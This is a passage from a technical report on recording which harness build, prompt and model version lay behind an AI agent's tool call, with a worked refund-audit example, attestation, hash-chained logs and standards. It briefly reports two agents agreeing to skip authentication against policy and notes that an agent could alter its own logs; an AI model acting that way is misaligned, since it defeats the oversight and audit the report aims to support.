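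It also works badly for agents whose harness is written in a language such as Python, because the executable file is then the interpreter, which has the same digest whatever script it runs. A digest of the container image works better, provided the rule really uses one. In *Update plugin_agent_workloadattestor_docker.md*, a SPIRE reviewer replying to Souto explains that the Docker image selector should be a digest of the image's configuration, not its name and tag. This matters because a developer can move a tag to a new image.

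A rule can also require provenance. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes how the company's software finds the digest of the image a program is running from, fetches any signatures for that digest, and passes them to a server that decides whether to issue the identity. In the document's example, an image qualifies if it has either a sign-off from the security team or both build provenance from GitHub and a security scan.

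The resulting identity usually doesn't reveal the digest. Teleport's example builds the SPIFFE ID from the application's label, so every approved build gets the same one. If the retailer approved its three harness images this way, the ID would show the refund server that one of them had called, but not which one. That would rule out a stranger's program using a stolen secret, but all twelve configurations would remain candidates.

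To reduce the twelve to four, the digest itself has to reach a log. Administrators have several ways to arrange this:

- They can put it in the SPIFFE ID. Defakto's *Workload Attestation Methods* lists the ID's path among the places where its product can insert facts about a program. But the ID then changes with every release, along with any access rule that mentions it. An X.509 certificate, the most common form of SVID, must contain exactly one SPIFFE ID, so it can't hold a lasting ID and a build-specific one side by side.
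- They can put it in a separate field of the certificate. Dapr's *Workflow history signing* describes this for Dapr, a toolkit for distributed programs. From version 1.19, on Kubernetes, each certificate lists the program's images and, where Dapr can resolve them, their digests. Dapr takes the list from Kubernetes, so the program can't alter it.
- They can keep it in the identity system's own logs. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* has a setting for which selectors may appear in diagnostic logs, since some values are sensitive. An administrator could therefore use a digest to decide on an identity and have no record of it afterwards.

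Dapr's arrangement fits the refund case best because the ID stays the same while the digest changes. If an operator also turns on history signing, a preview feature, Dapr saves the certificates with each workflow's record. The operator can then search for every workflow that a faulty image executed. The retailer needs this search to find other wrongful refunds, although it works only for faults in an image.

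SPIFFE's specification advises leaving facts that are likely to change out of an SVID, because a statement may be true when the authority signs it and false by the time the program uses it. An image digest stays accurate for as long as the container runs, but a prompt from a dashboard may change within the hour. The prompt's digest therefore belongs in the log entry for each call, not in the certificate.

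### Remote attestation

SPIRE and Dapr depend on the operating system and the platform to describe a process correctly, and an administrator with enough access could make them lie. Remote attestation moves the trust to the processor. The IETF's architecture for it, called RATS, distinguishes the attester that produces evidence, the verifier that checks it, and the relying party that acts on the result. In the refund case it might work like this:

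1. The retailer starts the harness in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host computer. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide this. The processor computes a digest of what it loads, called a measurement.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The processor returns a report containing the number and the measurement, signed with a key that never leaves the hardware. The number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
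3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of expected values.
4. The refund server, as the relying party, receives the result and logs it with the call.

Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that an agent can present a valid credential while running altered code. Attestation closes this gap, but it needs a list of expected values to compare measurements against. If a measurement matches no known build, the retailer learns only that the code is unfamiliar. Build provenance can supply the list, so attestation works best when combined with it.

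The measurement covers only what is present when the processor takes it at the start. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing an agent's tools when a session begins so that the measurement can include them, but they present this as a speculative extension rather than current practice. They also stress that verified code does not guarantee good behavior when a model chooses the actions. This is a serious limit for anyone deciding in advance whether to trust an agent, but it matters less to an investigator who wants to know which code to examine.

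Attestation is also no use if the agent can agree to skip it. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a test by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, against their stated policy. They conclude that ordinary code outside the model has to enforce such checks.

The most complete design they describe is Bodea and colleagues' Trusted Agent Platform. It extends the protected environment to the GPU that runs the model, and links each action to the attested identity, the input and the policy decision. A retailer that ran its own model this way could identify nearly everything behind a refund, but most retailers rent a model from a company that runs it elsewhere.

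### The model that nobody outside can inspect

For a hosted model, the names in the manifest and the response both come from the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered dated names, which, unlike aliases, are meant to keep referring to the same version of a model. In 2023 OpenAI also added a `system_fingerprint` to its chat responses, an opaque value that changes when the serving configuration does. Customers can use it to detect a change but can't compute it themselves, so it is not a digest in the sense used here.

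A provider could go further and sign each response together with the model's name. The signature would stop the provider from later denying what it had reported, but the reported name could still be wrong.

There is some reason to doubt that a model's name reliably identifies what is running. Chen and colleagues (2024), cited by Su and colleagues, found that a commercial model's behavior changed substantially within months while its name stayed the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) draws attention to changes after which the provider still regards the model as the same. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. This need not mean fraud, because a different default prompt or compressed weights also change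 the outputs.

Researchers have tried to identify models from their answers alone. According to *Referential Security*, LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight queries. Su and colleagues used a similar method on small models and reached only 76.7% accuracy in a three-way choice, where guessing would give 33.3%. Two of their models gave identical answers to 37.5% of the questions, even though one was more than four times as large as the other.

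*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a harder problem, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. For each returned answer, the auditor uses this copy to compute

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

where the sums run over the tokens of the answer, *s* is how surprising a token is to the claimed model, *H* is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. A high *z* means that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write the answer. Honest providers also change settings such as temperature, which shifts all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that best centers them. The audit raises an alarm if too many answers still score above 3.

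On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, of which a substitute answered a tenth, the audit caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The exceptions are instructive. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B with ordinary user settings:

| Model that answered 10% of requests | Audits that detected it |
|---|---|
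| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by another provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 0% |

The model in the last two rows is the previous release of the same size. When its developer hosted it, the audit caught only 7% of cases, even when a quarter of the requests went to it. The retailer would worry about this kind of swap, between closely related models, because its own two model versions are presumably a newer and an older release of one product.

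Even a successful audit is weak evidence about which model chose a particular refund. If a provider diverts one request in ten, there is a 90% chance, without further evidence, that the advertised model chose the $4,800 refund. The retailer would also have had to run the audit at about the time of the refund. If the model's weights are secret, nobody outside the company can run the audit.

The harness makes identification even harder because its prompts and rules alter the text that comes back. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) therefore looks at what a coding agent does, such as whether it retries immediately after an error or first inspects the cause. An agent's logs could supply this evidence long after the event, but any identification would still be inferred from behavior, with the limits that Su and colleagues prove.

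Attestation by the provider would be better evidence. According to Su and colleagues, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that statistical tests miss subtle substitutions, and then proposed running hosted models in protected hardware. A provider could publish a digest of a model's weights without revealing the weights, and attest that the machine answering a request had loaded weights that match it. The retailer could then replace the name in its manifest with the digest. Until providers offer this, the exact model name in each response is usually enough to tell which of two versions ran, unless there is a specific reason to doubt the provider.

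### Parts that change while the agent runs

The harness should hash each part just before sending it to the model, because a digest computed at deployment can go out of date.

Feature flags are settings that a program looks up while it runs, often so that a company can try a change on some of its users. With ten on-off flags, one harness image can behave in up to 1,024 ways, so the manifest should contain the flags' values for the session, not just their names.

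An agent's memory can change on every turn, so it needs its own digest outside the manifest. *AgentDID* (2026) has the agent and the other party each hash their own copy of the conversation, and a mismatch shows that the agent has lost some of its context. An investigator could use the same digest to check that a saved transcript is the one the model received.

When a skill is loaded at run time, the harness can hash it and add the digest to the record of every later call. The installer in *A Deterministic Control Plane* rejects a skill whose digest differs from the registered one. Rejecting changed skills keeps the record stable but blocks the automatic updates that make skills from a tool server convenient.

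Instructions that the agent edits itself are harder to verify, because no outside registry holds the new text. Attestation can still help indirectly. If the retailer has good evidence that harness image 7be1 was running, and its source code shows that it hashes the exact instructions it sends and saves a copy, then the digests it reports deserve nearly as much trust as the attestation. This holds only if the agent can't modify the harness or its log, so if a coding agent has free access to the machine it runs on, the log would need to be kept on another machine.

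### The objection that digests multiply and mean nothing

A team that edits its prompt every week, ships a harness build every month and uses four model versions in a year could have 52 × 12 × 4 = 2,496 different manifests. The retailer has to store each of the 52 + 12 + 4 = 68 parts only once, and it needs manifests only for combinations that actually ran. An investigator would seldom search by manifest. After finding a fault in prompt c40f, the retailer would search for every refund made with c40f, whatever the build and model. This is a good reason to record the digest of each part as well as the single value for the whole.

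Digests mean nothing to people, but a log can solve this by showing a readable version string next to each one. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) makes a better criticism, which is that a digest changes as completely for a renamed variable as for a malicious instruction. It proposes computing separate signatures for a skill's prompt, code and tools, so that similar versions have similar signatures. These would help a reviewer sort hundreds of edits by how much they changed the skill.

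They would be a poor replacement for digests in an investigation, because they treat a paraphrased prompt as the same prompt. Su and colleagues found a paraphrase that changed the digest but none of the agent's decisions on 120 tasks, so some mismatches are harmless. An engineer with two different digests can compare the stored texts later and decide whether the difference mattered. If the log had recorded the same value for both prompts, nobody could tell afterwards which refunds were issued under which prompt.

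## Designing an audit record for a tool call

The retailer's digests help an investigator only if the harness recorded them with the $4,800 refund. The record also needs to show on whose authority the agent acted, what the refund server did, and which entries in the other logs concern the same refund.

### The fields

| Field | What to write | What an investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
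| Agent identifier | The registry's lasting value for the agent | Follow the agent through its edits, or find its owner |
| Instance and session | The running copy and the conversation | Separate two refunds that overlapped in time |
| Manifest digest | The value computed just before the model request | Tell the configurations apart |
| Model returned | The exact name in the response, beside the name requested | Notice a fallback to another model |
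| Principal and delegation | Whose authority the call used, and each agent that passed it on | Work out who could have stopped it |
| Tool and version | The tool's name, the digest of the description the model read, the server's version | Tell a fault in the agent from a change in the tool |
| Arguments | The values or a digest of them, and which ones the harness filled in | Tell a model's mistake from a harness's |
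| Policy decision | The digest of the rules applied, the outcome and any person who approved | Tell a missing rule from a broken one |
| Result | The outcome and the server's own reference for it | Know whether money moved |
| Time | When the call left and when the answer came | Put events in order |
| Join keys | The IDs that other logs use for the same call | Find the matching entries |

The harness should record the call before sending it and record the result when it arrives. If the harness crashes in between, the first entry remains as a warning that a refund may have gone out. For calls that move money, the harness can wait to send the call until it has stored that entry.

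Keeping both the tool call's ID and the request ID makes it possible to identify retries. When the client resends a request after a broken connection, only the request ID changes. If a payment call has one tool call ID and two request IDs, the model made the call once, but the payment may have gone through twice.

The delegation field can stay short if it points to a fuller record. At a November 2026 webinar, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank listed what every grant of authority should record, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. Her list covers the principal, the grantor, the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the actor may act alone, how long the grant lasts and whether the actor may pass it on. None of this changes from one refund to the next, so the field needs only the grant's ID and the chain of actors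 for each call.

Arguments are harder to record because they often contain personal data. Some designs store only a digest, but an ordinary digest hides very little when there are few possible values. A six-digit order number has only a million, so someone who knew the amount in the call could hash them all in about a second and find the match. A keyed digest prevents this because nobody can recompute it without the secret key. The retailer could also store the arguments in plain form in a log that few people can open.

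*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit trails that reveal tampering, records the model's proposed action but not its reasoning, on the grounds that reasoning varies between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be covered by a contract that forbids customers to log it. A record without reasoning is enough to identify the deciding code but may not be enough to explain a decision, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on transcripts that contained reasoning. A company that is allowed to keep the reasoning can store it separately under the tool call's ID.

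### The record for the $4,800 refund

With invented values and shortened digests, the harness might write these two entries:

```
{
  "event":             "tool_call",
  "time":              "2026-07-30T14:06:51.208Z",
  "agent":             "agent-0417",
  "instance":          "pod-5e19",
  "session":           "chat-30562",
  "manifest":          "sha256:9f2c",
  "model_requested":   "model-a-2026-05-12",
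  "model_returned":    "model-a-2026-05-12",
  "principal":         "shop.example",
  "grant":             "grant-112",
  "delegation":        [],
  "tool":              "issue_refund",
  "tool_description":  "sha256:5b60",
  "arguments":         {"order": "81-2207", "amount": 4800},
  "filled_by_harness": ["order"],
  "policy":            {"rules": "sha256:a07d", "decision": "allow"},
  "call_id":           "call-6f3a",
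  "trace_id":          "7c1e5b0d93fa4e2286a1d4c0be93f512",
  "request_id":        7
}
{
  "event":             "tool_result",
  "time":              "2026-07-30T14:06:51.894Z",
  "call_id":           "call-6f3a",
  "server":            "refunds.shop.example",
  "server_version":    "1.14.2",
  "outcome":           "paid",
  "payment_ref":       "pay-90417"
}
```

The delegation list is empty because the agent acts directly for the retailer. The trace ID leads to the harness's telemetry, and the payment reference leads to the payment service's log.

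The investigator looks up manifest 9f2c in the retailer's store and compares its parts with the list of live configurations:

| Values compared so far | Configurations left |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | 12 |
| And the model returned | 6 |
| And the harness image in the manifest | 2 |
| And the prompt in the manifest | 1 |

The manifest digest alone would have narrowed the twelve candidates to one in one step. Checking each part is still worthwhile because it may rule out a possible cause. Suppose the two live prompts differed only in whether the agent "must" or "should" refuse late claims. The manifest lists prompt c40f, which uses "must", so the softer wording did not cause this refund, and the engineers can start with the harness and the model.

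A digest can also expose an incomplete list of live configurations. If somebody had changed a prompt without telling anyone, the manifest digest would match none of the twelve listed configurations, which would at least show that a thirteenth existed.

All this assumes that the harness wrote the truth. How safe that assumption is depends largely on which program wrote the record.

### Where to write it

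| Place | What it can record directly | What it has to take from others | What a faulty or dishonest agent could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Its own build, the prompt, the tool definitions, the settings, the model's answer | Whether the tool did what the server reported | Everything, if somebody has altered the harness |
| Gateway | The traffic that passes through it | The harness build, and what the harness does between messages | The build and agent it reports, or the whole call if it can go round the gateway |
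| Tool server | The credential, the arguments as they arrived, its own code and the outcome | Everything about the agent | Any self-reported value in the request |
| Several, with receipts | All of the above | Values that only one party knows | Values that were false from the start |

**Inside the agent.** The harness has the most information, so a record written there can be complete. Some products also add proof of authority. Biometric Update's *Nuggets, Innovation Labs advance governance for autonomous AI agents* describes a package for the LangChain framework that checks every tool call against a signed delegation and emits a signed receipt. According to the vendor, the receipt records who acted, on whose authority, under which constraints and with what declared intent, but the vendor's list doesn't include a build, prompt or model version. The package also runs inside the agent's program,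 so anyone who can change that program may be able to remove the package or use its signing key.

The model is a separate risk because its tool calls may be able to reach a log on the same machine. The harness should send each entry somewhere the agent has no permission to change or delete anything.

A gateway is a program that traffic has to pass through on its way to a model or a tool. One placed between the harness and the model receives the full prompt, the tool definitions and the settings, and can hash them itself, so the retailer would not have to rely on the harness for accurate digests. The gateway could identify the prompt and the model version but not the build, which would leave three of the twelve configurations. The deployment platform's record of which image each copy was running could then narrow the three to one.

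Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway that covers model, tool and API traffic. The gateway records both approvals and refusals, along with the policy behind each decision and the person and agent involved. The vendor says a full investigation still needs business outcomes from the application's records. For example, a gateway can log that the refund server returned "paid", but confirming that the customer received the money requires the payment service's records.

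A gateway records only the calls that pass through it. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed the use of four coding agents for 93 days. The session logs on the developers' machines held 6,775 model requests, of which the gateway had captured 91. The other 98.7% ran under subscription logins, which left no gateway record. This was a single small deployment, and a retailer has no reason to run its server-side agent under such logins. The retailer can also prevent unrecorded calls by giving the credentials for the model and the refund server to the gateway instead of the harness, so that any call that bypasses the gateway fails.

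A harness can record the wrong model even when its log is working correctly. In a controlled run of 60 requests on the same deployment, the gateway's routing policy sent every request to MiniMax-M2.7, while Claude Code's own log listed claude-sonnet-4-6. The gateway logged the model it chose, and Claude Code logged the model it was set to address. A company that routes requests through a gateway should take the "model returned" value from the gateway's log.

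Hou and colleagues had no shared request ID to link the two logs, so they matched entries that were close in time and agreed on model name and token counts. They have not measured how often this matching goes wrong. Requiring the names of the models that answered to match would have rejected all 60 pairs in the controlled run. If the harness had created an ID for each request and the gateway had logged it, the matching would have been unnecessary.

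The tool server that issues the refund is the best place to record what happened to the money, but it is a poor place to record the reason for the refund. It can log the manifest digest only if the harness sends it. If a different company runs the server, whoever runs the harness can't later edit that copy.

**At several places, with receipts.** The harness and the refund server can each hold proof of what the other reported:

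1. The harness computes a digest of the call, including the arguments and the manifest digest. It signs the digest and sends it with the request.
2. The refund server recomputes the digest, checks the signature, logs both and carries out the refund.
3. The server returns a signed receipt with the same digest, the outcome and the time.
4. The harness stores the receipt beside its own entry.

An investigator can then use a mismatch between the harness's and the server's entries to narrow down what happened. If only the harness has an entry, either the call never arrived or somebody removed the server's entry, and a stored receipt would show which. If only the server has an entry, either the harness failed to log the call or another program used the harness's credential. If the two entries give different amounts, the signed digest shows which one was altered.

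Receipts cannot show whether the harness sent the correct identifier. If it sends 9f2c while running a different prompt, both logs will contain 9f2c and will match. The parties would need separate evidence, such as a gateway's own digest or attestation, to discover the error.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside anchors

Whoever keeps a log can usually edit it. A hash chain makes many edits detectable by including the previous entry's digest in the calculation of the next:

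*h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))*

Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, *record(i)* is the entry at position *i*, and *h(0)* is a fixed starting value. Each entry is stored with its *h(i)*.

Suppose somebody changes the amount in entry 2 from $4,800 to $480. An auditor who recomputes *h(2)* gets a different value from the stored one. If they also replace the stored *h(2)*, then *h(3)* no longer matches, because it is computed from *h(2)*, and so on to the end of the log. The same calculation reveals whether somebody has inserted an entry, moved one or removed one from the middle.

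A hash chain does not show whether entries are missing from the end of a log. If somebody deletes the last 50 of 1,000 entries, the remaining 950 still form a valid chain, because no entry's digest depends on later entries. Someone who controls the whole log can also change entry 2 and recompute every later digest, and the resulting chain will pass every check.

A signature on each entry stops anyone without the signing key from recomputing the chain, but the company that runs the log normally has the key. Signatures also don't reveal whether entries were deleted from the end of the log, since every remaining signature is still valid.

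An outside anchor deals with both problems. The retailer periodically sends the latest *h(i)* and the number of entries to someone with no reason to help it cheat, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. If the log later has fewer entries, or a different digest at that position, it no longer matches the anchor.

| What somebody does to the log | Chain alone | Chain and signatures | Chain and outside anchor |
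|---|---|---|---|
| Edits one old entry | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edits an entry and recomputes the rest | Missed | Detected, unless the editor has the key | Detected, if the entry came before the last anchor |
| Deletes the latest entries | Missed | Missed | Detected, if they came before the last anchor |
| Writes a false entry in the first place | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Entries written since the last anchor are unprotected, so anchoring more often leaves fewer unprotected. With a million entries spread evenly over a day, hourly anchors leave up to about 41,700 unprotected. Anchoring every minute reduces this to about 700.

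*Agent Flight Recorder* places its anchors on a blockchain. The product that Help Net Security describes uses witnesses run by people outside the platform team, who can show that nobody has rewritten or shortened the history they have already seen. It also commits log digests to a transparency log. Such logs usually arrange the digests in a tree, so an auditor can check one entry among a million with about 20 digests instead of recomputing the whole chain. The anchor must be outside the log keeper's control, but it doesn't have to be on a blockchain.

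None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate. If the retailer's harness logs 9f2c while running something else, a well-anchored chain will preserve that mistake for years. A similar limit applies to agent cards, the files in which agents describe their skills to one another under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. A provider may sign its card, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not establish that the card's claims are truthful or safe.

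Anchoring makes some lies harder because the vendor can no longer wait for a customer to complain about a refund and then change that entry. It has to falsify the entry before the next anchor, when it doesn't yet know which of its million calls anyone will dispute.

### Do the proposed formats identify the deciding code?

Four formats from 2026 differ widely on this point:

| Format | Values that describe the deciding code | Configurations left in the refund case |
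|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail, required fields only | Agent version | 12 |
| Agent Audit Trail, with recommended and optional fields | Agent version, model, configuration hash | 1, if the hash covers everything |
| Runtime transaction schema for coding agents | Agent product, model requested and model that answered | 6 |
| Agent-to-agent audit event | None | 12 |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Digests of the agent's binary, tool wrappers and loaded skills or packages | 4, if each build has its own binary and the prompts are outside it |

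*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It describes a common log format with a hash chain, optional signatures and a fixed list of event types. Sharif also wrote the MCPS draft. *Agent Audit Trail* is an individual Internet-Draft, not an IETF standard, and the version of 29 March 2026 expired on 29 September.

The draft requires every record to contain an agent identifier, a version and a session. The version is the developer's release number, which in the refund case would be 1.0.0 for all twelve configurations. The model's name is optional. The draft recommends including a configuration hash in the first record of each session, but does not require it or define which files it must cover. If the retailer hashed its whole manifest there, an investigator could go from the refund back to the first record and find the configuration, provided nothing had changed during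 the session. The draft has an event for configuration changes, but does not require it to include the new hash. Repeating the hash in every record would solve this problem and add a few dozen bytes to each.

The agent identifier in Sharif's draft confuses an agent with its individual instances, which an investigator needs to tell apart. The draft defines it as identifying the agent instance, but recommends a value that survives restarts, and the example looks like the address of a whole agent. A retailer with fifty copies of its refund agent could interpret this as requiring one identifier for all of them or a different one for each.

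The draft also allows the tool's arguments to be logged only as plain hashes, which are open to the guessing described earlier. A reader of the log would not see the $4,800 and would have to look it up in a separate system using the record's ID.

Two details of the chain could help someone disguise the deletion of records. When a session ends without a closing record, monitoring systems should add one that gives a crash as the reason. Someone who deleted the last few records could therefore make the log look like the result of an ordinary crash, unless the session's final hash was already stored elsewhere, as the draft recommends. When a company has to erase personal data, it replaces the record with a marker that contains the old record's hash, and auditors accept the break in the chain. Anyone able to write such a marker could remove an inconvenient record in the same way. It would be safer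 to chain only keyed digests and store the contents separately, because the contents could then be deleted without breaking the chain.

Hou and colleagues designed their schema to measure the cost and success of coding work, so its gaps are understandable. It records the model requested, the model that answered and any fallbacks, which is better than most formats. But the agent field holds only a product name such as `claude_code`, and no field records the harness build or the prompt. A log in this format would not have distinguished Claude Code sessions before the faulty release of March 2026 from those after it.

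In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) gives an audit event for calls between agents that identifies the caller and the agent it calls, but not the build, prompt or model. The omission may partly reflect how such agents work together. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) explains that A2A lets one agent hand work to another without either revealing its internals, and concludes that production use will need richer audit trails than the protocol guarantees. A manifest digest suits this arrangement well. For example, an airline's agent could return one with every answer without revealing anything about its prompt, and the airline could produce the matching files if a dispute arose.

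*Agent Flight Recorder* comes closest to identifying, by default, the code that decided to make a tool call. It also links agents' logs. When one agent requests work from another, the second agent's record includes the hash of the first agent's event. However, none of its three kinds of code digest would cover a prompt loaded from a dashboard or a model that another company hosts.

### The AUDIT session at IETF 127

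A common format would need a standards body to take it up, and the IETF has started to consider the subject. Kühlewind (2026) first asked for a session on it in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held the session in November, at IETF 127 in San Francisco.

The IETF session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, in which participants discuss whether a problem deserves a working group. The agenda allotted 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and a draft charter. Speakers presented three use cases: an end user's agent, cloud provisioning in a company, and auditing audio and text. The rules barred speakers from presenting drafts that propose solutions, so the session could not have chosen a record format.

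Flanagan lists the session among those at the meeting that dealt with identifying agents. By early December the IETF did not appear to have announced whether it would form a working group. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft architecture is the clearest sign so far of what such a group might build. Its May version, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), combines audit records with records of agents' interactions, references to attestation evidence and receipts from transparency logs. An attestation reference could lead an investigator to evidence of which code ran, if the attestation covered the prompt as well as the harness.

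### What EU law requires of logs

Sharif wrote the Agent Audit Trail largely to meet the EU AI Act, which requires logs for "high-risk" systems. Three of its articles, as adopted in 2024, set the main duties:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation.
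- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system, for the logs that it controls.

None of the three requires a log to contain a harness build, a prompt or a model version. A lawyer could argue that they imply such a requirement, because a substantial modification is hard to identify from logs that look the same before and after it. The Act also requires the technical documentation to state the system's version. But a single version number may cover many configurations, and a company could comply with the wording of Article 12 without linking each event to the code behind it.

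Sharif's checklist overstates how specific the Act is. It presents four items as general requirements of Article 12, including the reference database for a search and the people who verified a match, but they apply only to remote biometric identification systems.

The draft also gives an outdated start date for the duties, 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

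The retailer would probably have no logging duty under these articles on either date, because customer refunds are not among the listed uses. Deciding whether people can have credit is a listed use. A good record of the refund agent's calls would still help the retailer with repair, recovery and disputes with suppliers.

### What it would cost

Sharif estimates that a record takes 500 to 800 bytes with only the required fields and up to 2,000 with optional ones. At 600 bytes a call, a million calls a day produce 600 MB of records daily, or 219 GB a year. The two refund entries above, with full-length digests and chain values, come to about 1,000 bytes, so a million such calls a day would produce 1 GB daily. If storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte a month, keeping a year of these entries costs about $7 a month.

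Signing also takes little processor time. Sharif puts the total overhead at about 2 milliseconds a record, which comes to about 33 minutes of processor time at a million records a day. A team could reduce this considerably by signing one chain value for each batch of records.

At these prices, the retailer has little reason to sample its audit records. It can keep all of them while still keeping only a tenth of its telemetry, as long as the two follow separate paths. The product that Help Net Security describes separates them for this purpose.

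The material that the digests refer to takes up more space than the records themselves. Prompts, manifests and harness images add little because the retailer stores each version once, but conversations are different for every customer. If each refund call followed 20 kB of text, a million calls a day would add 20 GB, over thirty times as much as the 600-byte records. The retailer could delete the conversations sooner than the records. It could then still identify the configuration behind an old refund, but could no longer replay the claim to see how often that configuration gets it wrong.
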